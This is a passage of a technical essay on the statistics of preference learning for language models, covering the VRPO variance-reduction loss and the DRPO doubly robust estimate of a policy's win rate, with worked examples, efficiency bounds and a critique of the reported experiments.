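For each prompt, the labelled pair and the new pairs come from the same reference policy, so L_same and L_new have the same average over repeated draws, for any θ and however bad the auxiliary model is. The correction L_new − L_same therefore averages to zero, and the full loss has the same average as L_label. This is a control variate with its weight λ fixed at 1, where L_same is the noisy quantity and L_new is its known mean. If the developer has the wrong reference policy, the correction may not average to zero and the estimate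 can be biased.

The correction is usually not zero in any one dataset. If the dataset happens to contain too many pairs of some type, L_same gives that type too much weight, and the correction removes the excess.

The correction also changes how strongly each label affects the main model. On each comparison, the slope of L_label with respect to the reward difference is p − Z and the slope of L_same is p − q, so subtracting the second from the first leaves q − Z. Suppose the main model gives Y1 a 75% chance and the auxiliary model gives it 90%. In ordinary training, a label for Y1 raises the reward difference with weight 0.25. Under VRPO the weight is 0.10, because it depends on the auxiliary model's probability instead. A label for Y2 lowers the difference with weight 0.90 instead of 0.75. The generated pairs supply the rest of the training signal.

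The same loss works for both two-stage RLHF and DPO, because only the formula for p changes. In two-stage RLHF, p comes from the reward model's scores, and the developer then uses the fitted model to train a policy with PPO or a similar algorithm. In DPO, p comes from the reward difference that the policy implies, so minimising the loss trains the policy directly.

### The variance that VRPO removes

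Theorem 6.2 of Ye and colleagues gives the covariance of the fitted parameters. The derivation starts from the gradient of the ordinary loss on one comparison, which is (p − Z)v, where v is the gradient of the main model's reward difference with respect to θ. For a linear reward, v is the feature difference between the two responses.

At the fitted value θ̂ the average gradient is zero. Expanding it around θ̄, the parameter that would fit best with unlimited data, gives

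θ̂ − θ̄ ≈ −A⁻¹ × (average gradient at θ̄),

where A is the expected matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If one comparison's gradient has covariance B, the average of n independent ones has covariance B/n. Therefore

Var(θ̂) ≈ A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n.

Statisticians call this a sandwich covariance because B sits between two copies of A⁻¹. If the model is correctly specified, A equals B and the formula reduces to the inverse Fisher information.

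VRPO doesn't change A, since its loss has the same average as the ordinary one at every θ. It can only change B. By the law of total variance, B is the sum of three parts:

- label noise, E[P(1 − P)vvᵀ];
- H = E[Var((p − P)v | X)], which measures how much the expected gradient differs between pairs of responses to the same prompt;
- prompt differences, Var(E[(p − P)v | X]).

Under VRPO, the gradient on one comparison becomes

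(q − Z)v + E[(p − q)v | X],

where the expectation is over new pairs for that prompt. Splitting its variance in the same way gives the same label noise and the same prompt differences. But in place of H there is now E[Var((q − P)v | X)], in which the auxiliary model's error, q − P, has taken the place of the main model's error, p − P. If the auxiliary model is exactly right, this part is zero and

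Var(θ̂_VRPO) ≈ A⁻¹(B − H)A⁻¹/n.

H is a covariance matrix, so subtracting it can't increase the variance in any direction.

H is zero when the main model is correct, because p − P is then zero for every pair. It is also zero when the reference policy is deterministic, because each prompt then has only one possible pair and there is no variation between pairs. A policy sampled at a very low temperature is nearly deterministic, since it nearly always produces its most probable words, so VRPO should help little in that case.

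The exact covariance also has remainder terms. Some come from cutting off the Taylor expansion and shrink faster than 1/n. Another comes from the auxiliary model's error and equals E[Var((q − P)v | X)]/n. This term also shrinks faster than 1/n if the error goes to zero as labels accumulate. If the error levels off at a positive value, the term stays in proportion to the main variance as n grows.

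The expansion requires A to be invertible and n to be large compared with the number of parameters. These assumptions are reasonable for a linear reward with a hundred features, but not for a network with billions of weights and a hundred thousand comparisons, where the theorem can only be a guide.

### An example with two kinds of pair

Suppose the main model uses only response length. For every prompt, the reference policy produces two kinds of pair equally often. In both kinds, Y1 is longer than Y2 by the same amount, so the model makes the same prediction for both. In kind A, the extra length is useful detail, and people choose Y1 90% of the time. In kind B, it is mostly padding, and they choose Y1 60% of the time. With unlimited data, the model fits p = 0.75 to both kinds.

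Take v = 1, so that the single parameter is the reward difference. The variance of one gradient is then the variance of one label, 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and it splits into two parts:

- label noise within each kind, (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4)/2 = 0.165;
- the difference between the kinds, 0.15² = 0.0225, which is H.

VRPO with a correct auxiliary model removes the 0.0225, which cuts the variance of the estimated reward difference by 12%, from 5.33/n to 4.69/n. With VRPO, 880 labels therefore give the same precision as 1,000 labels without VRPO.

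Setting the slope of the three-term loss to zero gives the estimate itself:

p̂ = (q_A + q_B)/2 + average of (Z − q) over the labelled pairs.

A slightly unlucky batch of 100 comparisons might have 60 pairs of kind A and 40 of kind B, with Y1 winning 54 and 24 of them respectively. The ordinary estimate is 78/100 = 0.78, which is too high because kind A is over-represented. If the auxiliary model uses the share of wins in each kind, 0.9 and 0.6, then Z − q averages to zero and p̂ = (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75.

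Pollsters call this post-stratification. If a poll reaches too many pensioners, pollsters calculate the result separately for each age group and then average the results, weighting each group by its share of the population in the census. In RLHF, the reference policy takes the place of the census. The developer has the model that produces the two kinds, and so knows that they are equally common. The auxiliary model was trained only on the same 100 labels, so the gain comes from knowing the sampling distribution and not from extra labels.

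VRPO reduces the variance more when the main reward model is less accurate. If the model's errors on the two kinds were 0.05 instead of 0.15, with the same average of 0.75, VRPO would reduce the variance by only 1.3%. If people always chose Y1 in kind A and were evenly divided over kind B, the reduction would be a third. A developer who uses a better reward model therefore has less misspecification but gains less from VRPO.

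The example also depends on both kinds occurring for the same prompt. If half the prompts always produced kind A and the other half kind B, all of the 0.0225 would come from differences between prompts. VRPO would not reduce it, because L_same and L_new use the same prompts. Removing it would require a large pool of unlabelled prompts from the same source as the labelled ones.

### What can go wrong with the auxiliary model

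A poor auxiliary model can make the estimate noisier, but it doesn't bias the estimate if the developer fits the model on separate data.

| Auxiliary probabilities for kinds A and B | Variance of one gradient | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (correct) | 0.165 | −12% |
| 0.7 and 0.4 (too low by the same amount) | 0.165 | −12% |
| 0.8 and 0.7 (right order, too cautious) | 0.175 | −7% |
| 0.75 and 0.75 (no better than the main model) | 0.1875 | none |
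| 0.6 and 0.9 (swapped) | 0.255 | +36% |

An auxiliary model that underrates Y1 by 20 points on every pair works as well as a perfect one, because the constant error cancels between L_same and L_new. Only errors that differ between pairs add variance. If the probabilities were swapped, VRPO would correct in the wrong direction. In the batch with 60 pairs of kind A, it would move the estimate from 0.78 to 0.81, further from the true 0.75. Over many batches, the estimate would still average 0.75.

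Overfitting is a different problem. A large auxiliary model can memorise its training labels, so that q equals Z on every labelled pair. L_label and L_same then cancel exactly, leaving only L_new. The human labels now affect the main model only through the auxiliary model's guesses about new pairs, and nothing corrects those guesses. The usual remedy is cross-fitting, which splits the comparisons into, say, five parts and predicts each part with an auxiliary model trained on the other four. Using an off-the-shelf AI judge that never saw the labels also avoids the problem.

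The variance reduction also depends on the number of generated pairs. L_new is an average over all the responses the reference policy could generate, which a developer can only approximate with m new pairs per prompt. The approximation adds E[Var((p − q)v | X)]/m to the variance of the gradient. With a correct auxiliary model, this term is exactly H/m, so a single new pair per prompt adds back all the variance that the correction removed. With four new pairs, VRPO keeps three quarters of the reduction, and with ten it keeps 90%. Generating fresh pairs on each pass through the data has a similar effect to raising m. Using more pairs takes more computation, since with ten new pairs the main model has to process eleven pairs for every label.

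Flexible main models face one more difficulty. Since the cross-entropy loss is linear in z, the two terms on the labelled pairs simplify to

L_label − L_same = −average of (Z − q) × (estimated reward difference).

This expression has no lower bound. If the annotator chose Y1 and q was 0.9, the loss keeps falling as the model raises the reward difference on that pair. Only L_new, which is never negative, can offset this fall. In a model with a few parameters it does, because a change on one pair also changes the generated pairs. A network large enough to fit each labelled pair separately could drive the loss towards minus infinity, so it needs early stopping or some other limit even more than it does in ordinary DPO, where the loss can't fall below zero.

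### The same estimator in survey sampling

In the example, VRPO's estimate is the average prediction plus the average gap between labels and predictions. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, traces this formula to the difference estimator that Cassel and colleagues published in 1976 for surveys in which some information is available for the whole population. Machine-learning researchers know the formula as prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method for combining a few human labels with many model predictions. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) notes that its estimator of a mean is the difference estimator.

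Mozer also considers a later version, PPI++, which multiplies the correction by a weight λ chosen to minimise the variance. Survey statisticians call it the generalized regression estimator. The same change to VRPO would give the loss

L_label + λ(L_new − L_same).

Ordinary training has λ = 0 and VRPO has λ = 1. Mozer says that with poor predictions the untuned estimator is no more precise than the labels alone, but it can be much less precise, as it is with the swapped auxiliary model. In large samples, tuning λ prevents this loss of precision, since λ = 0 is always available. In the example, tuning also achieves the full 12% cut with either auxiliary model, using a weight of 3 for the cautious one and −1 for the swapped one.

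The general theory explains why VRPO depends on misspecification. Xu, Witten and Shojaie (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Semiparametrically Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning*, study how far unlabelled data can improve any estimate. They begin with the ideal case where the analyst knows the input distribution exactly. Their main tool is the influence function, which describes how far one data point moves the estimate. Knowing the input distribution lets the analyst remove the part of the influence function that the inputs alone predict, which reduces the estimate's variance by the variance of that part.

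For a preference model, the input is the prompt with its two responses, and the influence of one comparison is A⁻¹(Z − p)v. Its average for a given input is A⁻¹(P − p)v. The removable variance is therefore the sandwich formula with H plus the term for differences between prompts in the middle. VRPO removes only H, because the distribution of responses to a prompt is known but the distribution of prompts is not. The same argument, applied to the responses alone, shows that no regular estimator with only this information can remove more than H in large samples.

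Xu and colleagues call a parameter well-specified if its value doesn't depend on the distribution of the inputs. In the example, the length model fits 0.75 when the two kinds are equally common but 0.81 when 70% of pairs are of kind A, so it helps to know the true mix. If people chose Y1 75% of the time in both kinds, the model would fit 0.75 for any mix, and an unlucky mix would do no harm. Xu and colleagues prove that knowing the input distribution never lowers the attainable variance for a well-specified parameter.

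They describe the ideal case as mainly theoretical, because analysts rarely know the distribution of their inputs. RLHF is a partial exception, because the developer owns the model that generates the responses.

Xu and colleagues also construct a "safe" estimator that is at least as precise as the ordinary one in large samples, even if the auxiliary predictions are useless. It regresses each data point's estimated influence on the centred predictions and subtracts only what the regression explains. PPI++ does much the same with a single weight, while the safe estimator uses a matrix of weights, one for each combination of parameter and prediction. *Dependable Exploitation of High-Dimensional Unlabeled Data in an Assumption-Lean Framework* (2026) similarly finds that, in regressions with very many variables, a simple correction beats using the labels alone only if the analyst can estimate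 the average outcome for each input accurately enough. Otherwise, the unlabelled data can make the estimate worse. It also proposes an estimator with a guarantee against losing precision. VRPO has no such guarantee when its weight is fixed at 1.

A matrix of weights is impractical for a language model, but estimating a single λ takes little compute. A developer could estimate it from last-layer gradients on held-out comparisons, for instance, and a value near zero would suggest that the auxiliary model isn't helping.

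### Experiments

Ye and colleagues tested VRPO on small language models and used automated judges instead of people to compare the results.

Experiments on IMDb, a collection of film reviews, covered all four combinations of a correct or wrong reference policy with a correct or wrong auxiliary model. According to the derivation above, the two mistakes have different effects. With the correct reference policy, a wrong auxiliary model affects only the variance. With a wrong reference policy, a correct auxiliary model still supplies true preference probabilities, but for the wrong mix of responses, which can shift the estimate unless the main model is correct. If the reference policy and the auxiliary model are both wrong, the estimate isn't guaranteed to be right.

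The largest gains are on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains human comparisons of an assistant's replies. In the abstract of the 2025 conference version by Ye and colleagues, judges favoured 77–81% of VRPO's responses over the baselines. The sixth version, from February 2026, gives a wider range of 53–98% against DPO and related methods. The win rate was 78–81% against DPO itself and 53–64% against Dr. DPO, a variant designed to tolerate mislabelled pairs.

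A win rate near 53% is hard to distinguish from a tie. If a judge compared answers to 500 prompts, the standard error would be 2.2 percentage points, which covers only the variation from the choice of prompts. Repeating the data collection and training would also change the win rate, and VRPO is supposed to reduce that variation.

The win rates against DPO, by contrast, look too large for the theory to explain. Suppose each prompt has one good and one bad response, and the judge always picks the good one and splits ties evenly. A win rate of 80% then means that VRPO's policy gives the good response 60 percentage points more often than DPO's, for example 95% of the time against 35%. But with 1,000 labels in the length example, a 12% cut in variance only lowers the standard error of the reward difference from 0.073 to 0.068, so the two policies would be almost identical.

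Real answers vary in more ways than this, and a judge that is sensitive to small but consistent differences can produce a lopsided score. The large-sample theory may also poorly describe a network that has nearly memorised its labels. L_new could then help in a way that Theorem 6.2 doesn't describe, because it trains the model on many responses that no annotator labelled, which may prevent overfitting. A comparison with a model trained on L_new alone would show how much of the gain comes from the auxiliary model's labels on new text and how much from the correction.

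Ye and colleagues also report improvements on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to general instructions, and a smaller gain on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. They tested the two-stage route by combining the variance-reduced reward model with PPO and with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that scores several responses to the same prompt against each other. These results include a win rate of 0.48 at temperature 0, slightly worse than even.

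A smaller gain would make sense on a dataset where the main model already fits people's preferences well, since H would be small. But Ye and colleagues don't estimate the variance of the fitted parameters directly, so their experiments can't confirm that explanation or show that variance reduction caused the larger gains elsewhere. A direct test would be to draw many datasets, train on each one with and without the correction, and compare how much the estimated reward differences vary across datasets.

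This test needs many training runs to detect a small effect. For example, detecting a 12% cut in the variance of a single reward difference at two standard errors would take about 1,000 independent runs of each method. Averaging over many reward differences and giving both methods the same datasets would reduce this number. The experiment is quite feasible for a small reward model on top of a frozen language model.

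### Related work since VRPO

No independent team appears to have published a replication of VRPO as of October 2026. The literature is confusing to search because other papers use the same name. *LLaDA 1.5* (2025) uses it for an unrelated method that reduces noise in likelihood estimates for diffusion language models, and *VRPO* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a way of training value models on noisy rewards.

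The most similar method from 2026 is *DeDPO* (2026), which adapts DPO to diffusion models for image generation and combines human comparisons with many cheap synthetic labels. Like VRPO, it borrows a debiasing technique from causal inference, here to keep errors in the synthetic labels from passing straight into the model. It reports results that match or exceed those from training on human labels alone, and that are clearly better than those from training on synthetic labels without the correction. This supports the general approach, but *DeDPO* mainly reduces the number of human labels needed, whereas VRPO starts from a fully labelled dataset and corrects for chance variation in which responses were sampled.

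Other methods use unlabelled responses without a correction that averages to zero. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) proves that some reward threshold separates winning from losing responses with high probability, and uses it to pseudo-label unpaired responses. With Mistral-7B-Instruct and 1% of the UltraFeedback preference dataset, this method beat strong baselines that used 10%. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to reward models for individual users. It first centres each pair's scores on their mean, so that scores for different prompts are comparable, and then repeatedly turns unlabelled responses into training data for that user.

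Pseudo-labels can save far more human effort than VRPO's correction because they add training signal from text that people haven't labelled. They are also riskier, because if the model that assigns them scores long answers too highly, the final model learns to do the same, and more unlabelled text won't fix this. VRPO would subtract the same error on the labelled pairs.

Statisticians who rank language models have gone further in treating the Bradley–Terry model as a convenient summary that may be false. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) combines human votes with an AI judge's predictions. Its inference remains valid when the preference model is misspecified, even if earlier votes determine which models are compared next. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) estimates the preference probabilities flexibly and finds the Bradley–Terry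 scores whose differences are closest to the estimated log-odds.

Under misspecification, this choice of target changes the result. In the two-kinds example, VRPO and ordinary training both target a reward difference of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, which reproduces the average preference of 75%. The two log-odds, 2.20 and 0.41, average 1.30, which corresponds to a preference of 79%. Estimating either number more precisely doesn't settle which one a developer should want.

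## Doubly robust estimates of how often a policy is preferred

Before paying for new comparisons, a developer may want to know a new policy's win rate, the probability that people prefer its response to the reference policy's. The win rate doesn't involve rewards, so it makes sense even when preferences are cyclic and the Bradley–Terry model is false. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate the win rate from old comparisons, in which both responses came from the reference policy. They then train a policy to maximise the estimate, a method they call doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO).

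Write P(x, y, y′) for the true probability that people prefer y to y′ as an answer to prompt x, and π for the policy under evaluation, the target policy. The win rate is

Win(π) = E[P(X, y, y′)], with y drawn from π and y′ from π_ref.

The labelled data contain no responses from π, so the developer has to predict how people would judge π's responses or reweight existing human judgments.

### Three estimators

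The direct method makes predictions. It uses an auxiliary preference model q, samples responses y from π, and compares them with the responses in the dataset. For one comparison its value is

D = ½[q̄(Y1) + q̄(Y2)], where q̄(Y) is the average of q(X, y, Y) over y drawn from π.

The estimate is the average of D over the dataset. It doesn't use the labels Z, except perhaps to train q, so any systematic error in q biases the estimate.

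Importance sampling uses the labels and no preference model. It weights each response by the importance ratio w(Y) = π(Y | X)/π_ref(Y | X) and averages

½[w(Y1)Z + w(Y2)(1 − Z)].

This is half the winner's ratio. If the target policy gives a response nine times as often as the reference policy does, the dataset contains too few examples of that response, so each of its wins counts nine times. The average is exactly right if the ratios are, but a few heavily weighted labels can dominate it.

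The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the labels to correct it. For one comparison its value is

D + ½[w(Y1) − w(Y2)][Z − q(X, Y1, Y2)].

The last bracket is the preference model's error on a label, and the ratios reweight errors on the reference policy's responses to estimate the error on the target policy's responses. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, similarly describe the importance-weighted part as a bias correction for the outcome model. They work with a numerical outcome for each text, whereas Xu and colleagues adapt the idea to comparisons. The idea comes from medical statistics, where a model of which patients receive a treatment corresponds to the reference policy and a model of their recovery corresponds to q.

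### Two responses, worked in full

Suppose there is one prompt with two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.1 and the target policy gives it with probability 0.9. People prefer A to B 80% of the time, and a label on two identical responses is a coin flip. The true win rate is

0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.74.

The importance ratio is 9 for A and 1/9 for B. With a perfect preference model, q̄ is 0.47 against A and 0.77 against B. Each comparison then contributes one of these values:

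| Pair | Share of data | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 1% | 4.5 | 0.47 |
| A and B, A wins | 14.4% | 4.5 | 1.51 |
| A and B, B wins | 3.6% | 0.056 | −2.94 |
| B and B | 81% | 0.056 | 0.77 |

Individual values can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 because only their average estimates a probability. Both columns average 0.74. The importance-sampling values jump between 0.056 and 4.5 depending on whether an A won, while most of the doubly robust values are close to 0.74.

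| Estimator | Average estimate | Variance per comparison | Standard error with 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.74 | 2.57 | 0.051 |
| Doubly robust, perfect q | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.024 |
| Doubly robust, q always 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.029 |
| Direct method, perfect q | 0.74 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Direct method, q always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Even a preference model that always predicts 0.5 cuts the variance by two thirds, because subtracting 0.5 from every label removes the contribution of identical pairs. If the developer knows the reference policy exactly, errors in q can't bias the doubly robust estimate, because q is only a control variate.

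The direct method is the most precise but also the riskiest, because its variance doesn't reflect the model's error. With the useless model, it returns 0.50 every time. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* calls this error plug-in bias and points out that it also makes confidence intervals unreliable. A debiased estimate has a valid standard error, which is the standard deviation of the per-comparison values divided by √n. In the example, 1,000 comparisons give a 95% interval of about ±0.05 with a perfect q and ±0.06 with the useless one.

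Old comparisons are still a poor substitute for new ones, since only 18% of them compare A with B. If the developer collected fresh labels comparing the target policy's responses with the reference policy's, the variance per comparison would be 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.19, a third of the best doubly robust figure.

### Using each comparison in both orders

A label that ranks Y1 above Y2 also ranks Y2 below Y1. One could ignore this, treat Y1 as the stand-in for the target policy and Y2 as its opponent, and average w(Y1)Z alone. This estimator is also unbiased, but its variance in the example is 5.69. Averaging w(Y1)Z with its mirror image, w(Y2)(1 − Z), reduces the variance to 2.57. This is slightly less than half, because only one of the two terms can be above zero on any comparison, which makes them negatively correlated.

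The doubly robust estimator gains more from using both orders. With a perfect q, its variance is 1.38 with one order and 0.57 with both. Part of the difference comes from identical pairs, where a coin flip weighted by 9 adds noise to the one-order version. The flip adds no noise to the two-order version because w(Y1) − w(Y2) is zero.

The compact formula for the doubly robust estimator requires q(x, y, y′) and q(x, y′, y) to add up to 1. An AI judge that scores a response higher when it comes first violates this condition. If a judge gave the first response 0.6 on every pair, the formula would return 0.84 on average instead of 0.74, even with exact importance ratios. Averaging the judge's scores over both orders fixes the problem. The DRPO training procedure avoids this bias because it adds a copy of every comparison with the responses swapped and scores both orders.

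### The efficiency bound

Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues gives the smallest MSE that any regular estimator (roughly, one that behaves smoothly under small changes in the true distribution) can reach in large samples. This semiparametric efficiency bound is the variance of the doubly robust value with perfect supporting models, divided by n, which comes to 0.57/n in the example.

The bound applies to estimators that must learn the preference probabilities from the n comparisons. The direct method with a perfect q is given those probabilities, so it doesn't violate the bound, even though it appears to beat it by a factor of more than 100. If it had to learn them, it would estimate P(A beats B) from the roughly 0.18n comparisons of A with B. A's share of wins in those comparisons has variance 0.16/(0.18n) = 0.89/n. The win rate is 0.1 + 0.8 × P(A beats B), so its estimate has variance 0.64 ×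 0.89/n = 0.57/n, which is no better than the doubly robust estimator's.

The bound assumes that the developer knows neither π_ref nor the form of the preferences. If the developer knows π_ref exactly, the bound is lower, because the developer can average over all the opponents π_ref might have produced, as VRPO does. In the example, this lowers the bound by only the 0.004. If the Bradley–Terry model were known to hold, comparisons of A with C and of B with C would also give information about A against B. An estimator that used them could have a lower variance, but it would lose its guarantee if the model did not hold.

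### Why the bias is a product

When the supporting models are only approximately right, Theorem 2 gives

MSE = bound + O(e_q/n) + O(e_ref/n) + O(e_q² × e_ref²).

Here e_q is the root mean squared error of q, and e_ref is the root mean squared error of the ratio between the estimated and the true reference policy. The two terms with n in the denominator are extra variance. In the example, the useless preference model adds 0.26/n to the variance. The last term is squared bias, which shrinks as n grows only if the models improve.

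The product arises because the correction subtracts the preference model's error, and does so exactly if the ratios are exact. With wrong ratios it subtracts the wrong multiple of the error, and the remainder is the error in q times the error in the ratio, averaged over pairs. In the example, with ŵ for the estimated ratios and q for the model's probability that A beats B,

bias = (q − 0.8) × [0.8 − 0.09(ŵ_A − ŵ_B)].

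Suppose q is 0.6 and the developer thinks that the reference policy gives A 20% of the time, when the true rate is 10%. The direct method averages 0.58. Importance sampling averages 0.40, which would make the new policy look worse than the old one. The doubly robust estimate averages 0.66. That is still wrong, but it would average the correct value, 0.74, if either q or the developer's figure for the reference policy were right. This property is called double robustness, and VRPO's loss also has it.

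The estimate can still be badly biased if both models are bad. It reaches the efficiency bound if both models' errors go to zero and the product of those errors shrinks faster than 1/√n. With 10,000 comparisons, 1/√n is 0.01, so two errors of 0.1 each are about at the limit. The method's main attraction is that neither model has to be accurate to within 1%, and 10% error is a realistic aim for flexible machine learning.

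Developers who sampled the responses from their own model know π_ref and don't need this protection. In a public dataset, several models may have written the responses, and the developer has to estimate π_ref by fine-tuning a model on them. If a dataset always pairs a strong model's response with a weak one's, no single reference policy describes it, because the two responses aren't independent draws from the same distribution.

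### Cross-fitting

Theorem 2 also assumes that q and the estimated reference policy are independent of the comparisons being averaged. Training q on the same labels moves its predictions towards them, which makes the correction too small. If q had memorised the labels, the correction would be zero and only the direct method would remain. Cross-fitting prevents this, as it does for VRPO's auxiliary model, but here the developer must also apply it to the estimated reference policy. Splitting the data into five parts requires training each supporting model five times. In their dialogue experiments, Xu and colleagues trained the preference models and the policy on the same dataset and describe no sample splitting, so the independence condition may not have held there.

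### From evaluation to training

DRPO chooses the policy with the highest estimated win rate, minus the usual penalty:

π̂ = the policy π that maximises Ŵin(π) − β KL(π ‖ π̂_ref),

where Ŵin is the doubly robust estimate and π̂_ref the estimated reference policy. The gradient has two parts. The direct part samples new responses from the current policy and raises the probability of those that q prefers to the responses in the dataset. The correction works on the labelled responses. If the annotator chose Y1, it makes Y1 more likely and Y2 less likely, with more force when q had expected the opposite. DRPO must sample as it trains, so it costs about as much as PPO and more than DPO.

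Maximising the win rate isn't always the same as maximising reward. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, a policy that can give the best response to every prompt is best on both measures. With a more limited policy, there may be a trade-off between winning often and winning by a lot. In the earlier example with long and short responses, a policy that always gave the long response would win 51.9% of comparisons against the reference policy, so DRPO would learn to write long responses even though short ones have the higher average reward. Which is better depends on what the developer wants. This question doesn't arise in Theorem 7, which assumes that the best policy is available.

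### The gap bounds

Theorem 5 drops the Bradley–Terry model and bounds the gap in win rate between DRPO's policy and the best policy in the class Π it searches:

gap = O(β + √(v/n) + v/n + e_ref × e_q).

Here v is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) index, which measures how many different patterns the policies in Π can produce. The β term is the part of the gap that comes from keeping the policy close to the reference policy. As in evaluation, the errors of the two supporting models are multiplied together, so the gap goes to zero if β does and either model is correct.

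Theorem 7 assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and bounds the suboptimality gap in reward. Write e_r for the root mean squared error of the estimated reward.

| Method | Bound, up to constants |
|---|---|
| DRPO | β + √(v/n) + v/n + e_ref × e_r |
| PPO | β + √(v/n) + v/n + e_r |
| DPO | exp(−c/β) + √(v/n)/β + e_ref |

In the DPO row, c is the smallest reward difference between the best and second-best response to any prompt. Making β proportional to 1/log n (the paper prints log n by mistake) removes the exponential term but multiplies the next term by log n. An error in the reward then worsens PPO, an error in the reference policy worsens DPO, and only the product of the two errors worsens DRPO. If both errors are 0.1, that product is 0.01.

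The table omits constants that weaken this comparison. Let M be the largest importance ratio. The appendix shows that DRPO's sampling term is of order M√(v/n), up to a logarithm, and its error term is M × e_ref × e_r. PPO's sampling term has no factor of M, and its error term is √M × e_r. DRPO's error term is therefore smaller only if e_ref is below about 1/√M. With M = 9, as in the example, the reference policy can be off by about a third. With M = 10,000, it can be off by only about 1%, and DRPO's sampling term is 10,000 times as large as PPO's.

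Ratios that large are normal for language models, because the ratio for a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios. If a new policy makes each token of a 100-token response 10% more likely, the response's ratio is about 14,000. The assumption that ratios are bounded still holds, but it doesn't help much. The DPO result needs the stronger condition that π_ref gives every possible response at least some fixed probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so this minimum can't exceed about 10^(−470).

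A finite VC index v also doesn't ensure a useful bound for large neural networks, because v usually grows at least as fast as the number of parameters. With v at a billion and n at 100,000 comparisons, √(v/n) is 100, while the gap between two win rates can't be more than 1.

Theorem 7 has another large constant because its proof turns a gap in win rate into a gap in reward. To convert it, the proof divides by the smallest slope of the sigmoid, which introduces the same exponential factor as in Zhu and colleagues' bound.

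A smaller upper bound doesn't prove a smaller gap, since the larger bound may be loose. Xu and colleagues respond that the sampling terms for PPO and DPO match lower bounds from Nika and colleagues. They also argue that in some settings PPO's gap is proportional to the reward error, and that DPO with a wrong reference policy can have a gap that never shrinks. These are examples of problems on which PPO and DPO do badly. When the reward model is nearly correct and the KL penalty is fixed, regularised regret is quadratic in the reward error, so PPO can do much better than its bound in the table.

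The bounds also do not reflect variance reduction. Replacing the useless preference model with a perfect one lowers the variance in the example from 0.83 to 0.57, but the √(v/n) term is the same for both. If that term scaled with the standard deviation, moving from importance sampling to the doubly robust estimator would cut it by 53%. The theorems support DRPO as protection against bias, but the argument for its precision depends on Theorem 2, which is about evaluating one fixed policy.

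### Clipping the ratios

Large ratios cause most of the variance, so practitioners cap them. Xu and colleagues clip them to the range from 0.04 to 2.5 during training. In the example, clipping lowers A's ratio from 9 to 2.5 and leaves B's at 1/9.

| Cap on the ratio | Variance, perfect q | Variance, q always 0.5 | Bias, q always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.25 | −0.11 |
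| 2.5 | 0.045 | 0.060 | −0.18 |

With a perfect q, clipping adds no bias, because the errors that the weights multiply average to zero on every pair. With the useless q, a cap of 2.5 leaves 27% of the correction, and the estimate averages 0.56. The squared bias is 0.031, so clipping lowers the MSE with fewer than about 25 comparisons and raises it with more. Importance sampling with the same cap would average 0.24, since it doesn't include a direct method estimate.

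Clipping thus moves the doubly robust estimate towards the direct method, which lowers variance but gives up double robustness. In training, the cap probably applies most of the time. If each token of a 100-token response becomes 1% more likely, the ratio is already 2.7. DRPO as trained must therefore depend more on its preference model than the theorems suggest.

The implementation treats the clipped ratio as a fixed weight on the gradient of the response's log-probability, so a response whose ratio exceeds the cap still influences the policy, though less than it would without the cap. Differentiating the clipped ratio instead would give such a response no influence.

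### Experiments

The cleanest test uses IMDb film reviews, because the true preferences are known. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model to continue reviews, labelled pairs of its continuations with a sentiment classifier, and trained a target policy on them with DPO. The target policy's true win rate was 0.681. They then estimated this rate using right and wrong versions of the preference model and the reference policy. The wrong preference model output a random number between 0 and 1, and the wrong reference policy was the base model before fine-tuning.

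Over 500 simulations, the MSE was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons when both models were right. It was moderately low when one was right. When both were wrong it was far higher, and it barely improved after 800 comparisons. A second version with a 7-billion-parameter model gives exact figures:

| Comparisons | Both right | Only reference policy right | Only preference model right | Both wrong |
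|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0022 | 0.0249 | 0.0669 | 0.2652 |
| 1,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0188 | 0.0214 | 0.0693 |
| 2,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0168 | 0.0134 | 0.0433 |
| 3,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0166 | 0.0084 | 0.0460 |

When both models are right, the MSE falls roughly as 1.2/n, as expected for an unbiased estimate. When only the preference model is right, the MSE is about 20 times higher but still falls. When only the reference policy is right, it levels off near 0.0166, which corresponds to a bias of about 0.13, although by Corollary 3 it should go to zero. The likely reason is that the experiment clipped these ratios at 100, which biases the estimate precisely when the preference model is wrong. The results from the larger model therefore support double robustness better when only the preference model is right than when only the reference policy is.

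For policy training, Xu and colleagues used TL;DR with a 1-billion-parameter model and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) data with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They ran DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model and with a general preference model, which can represent cyclic preferences, and compared the results using a GPT-4o-based judge. On TL;DR, both versions clearly beat PPO and DPO. On HH, the version with the general model did best, while the Bradley–Terry version was about level with DPO and had a 57% win rate against PPO, which used the same reward model.

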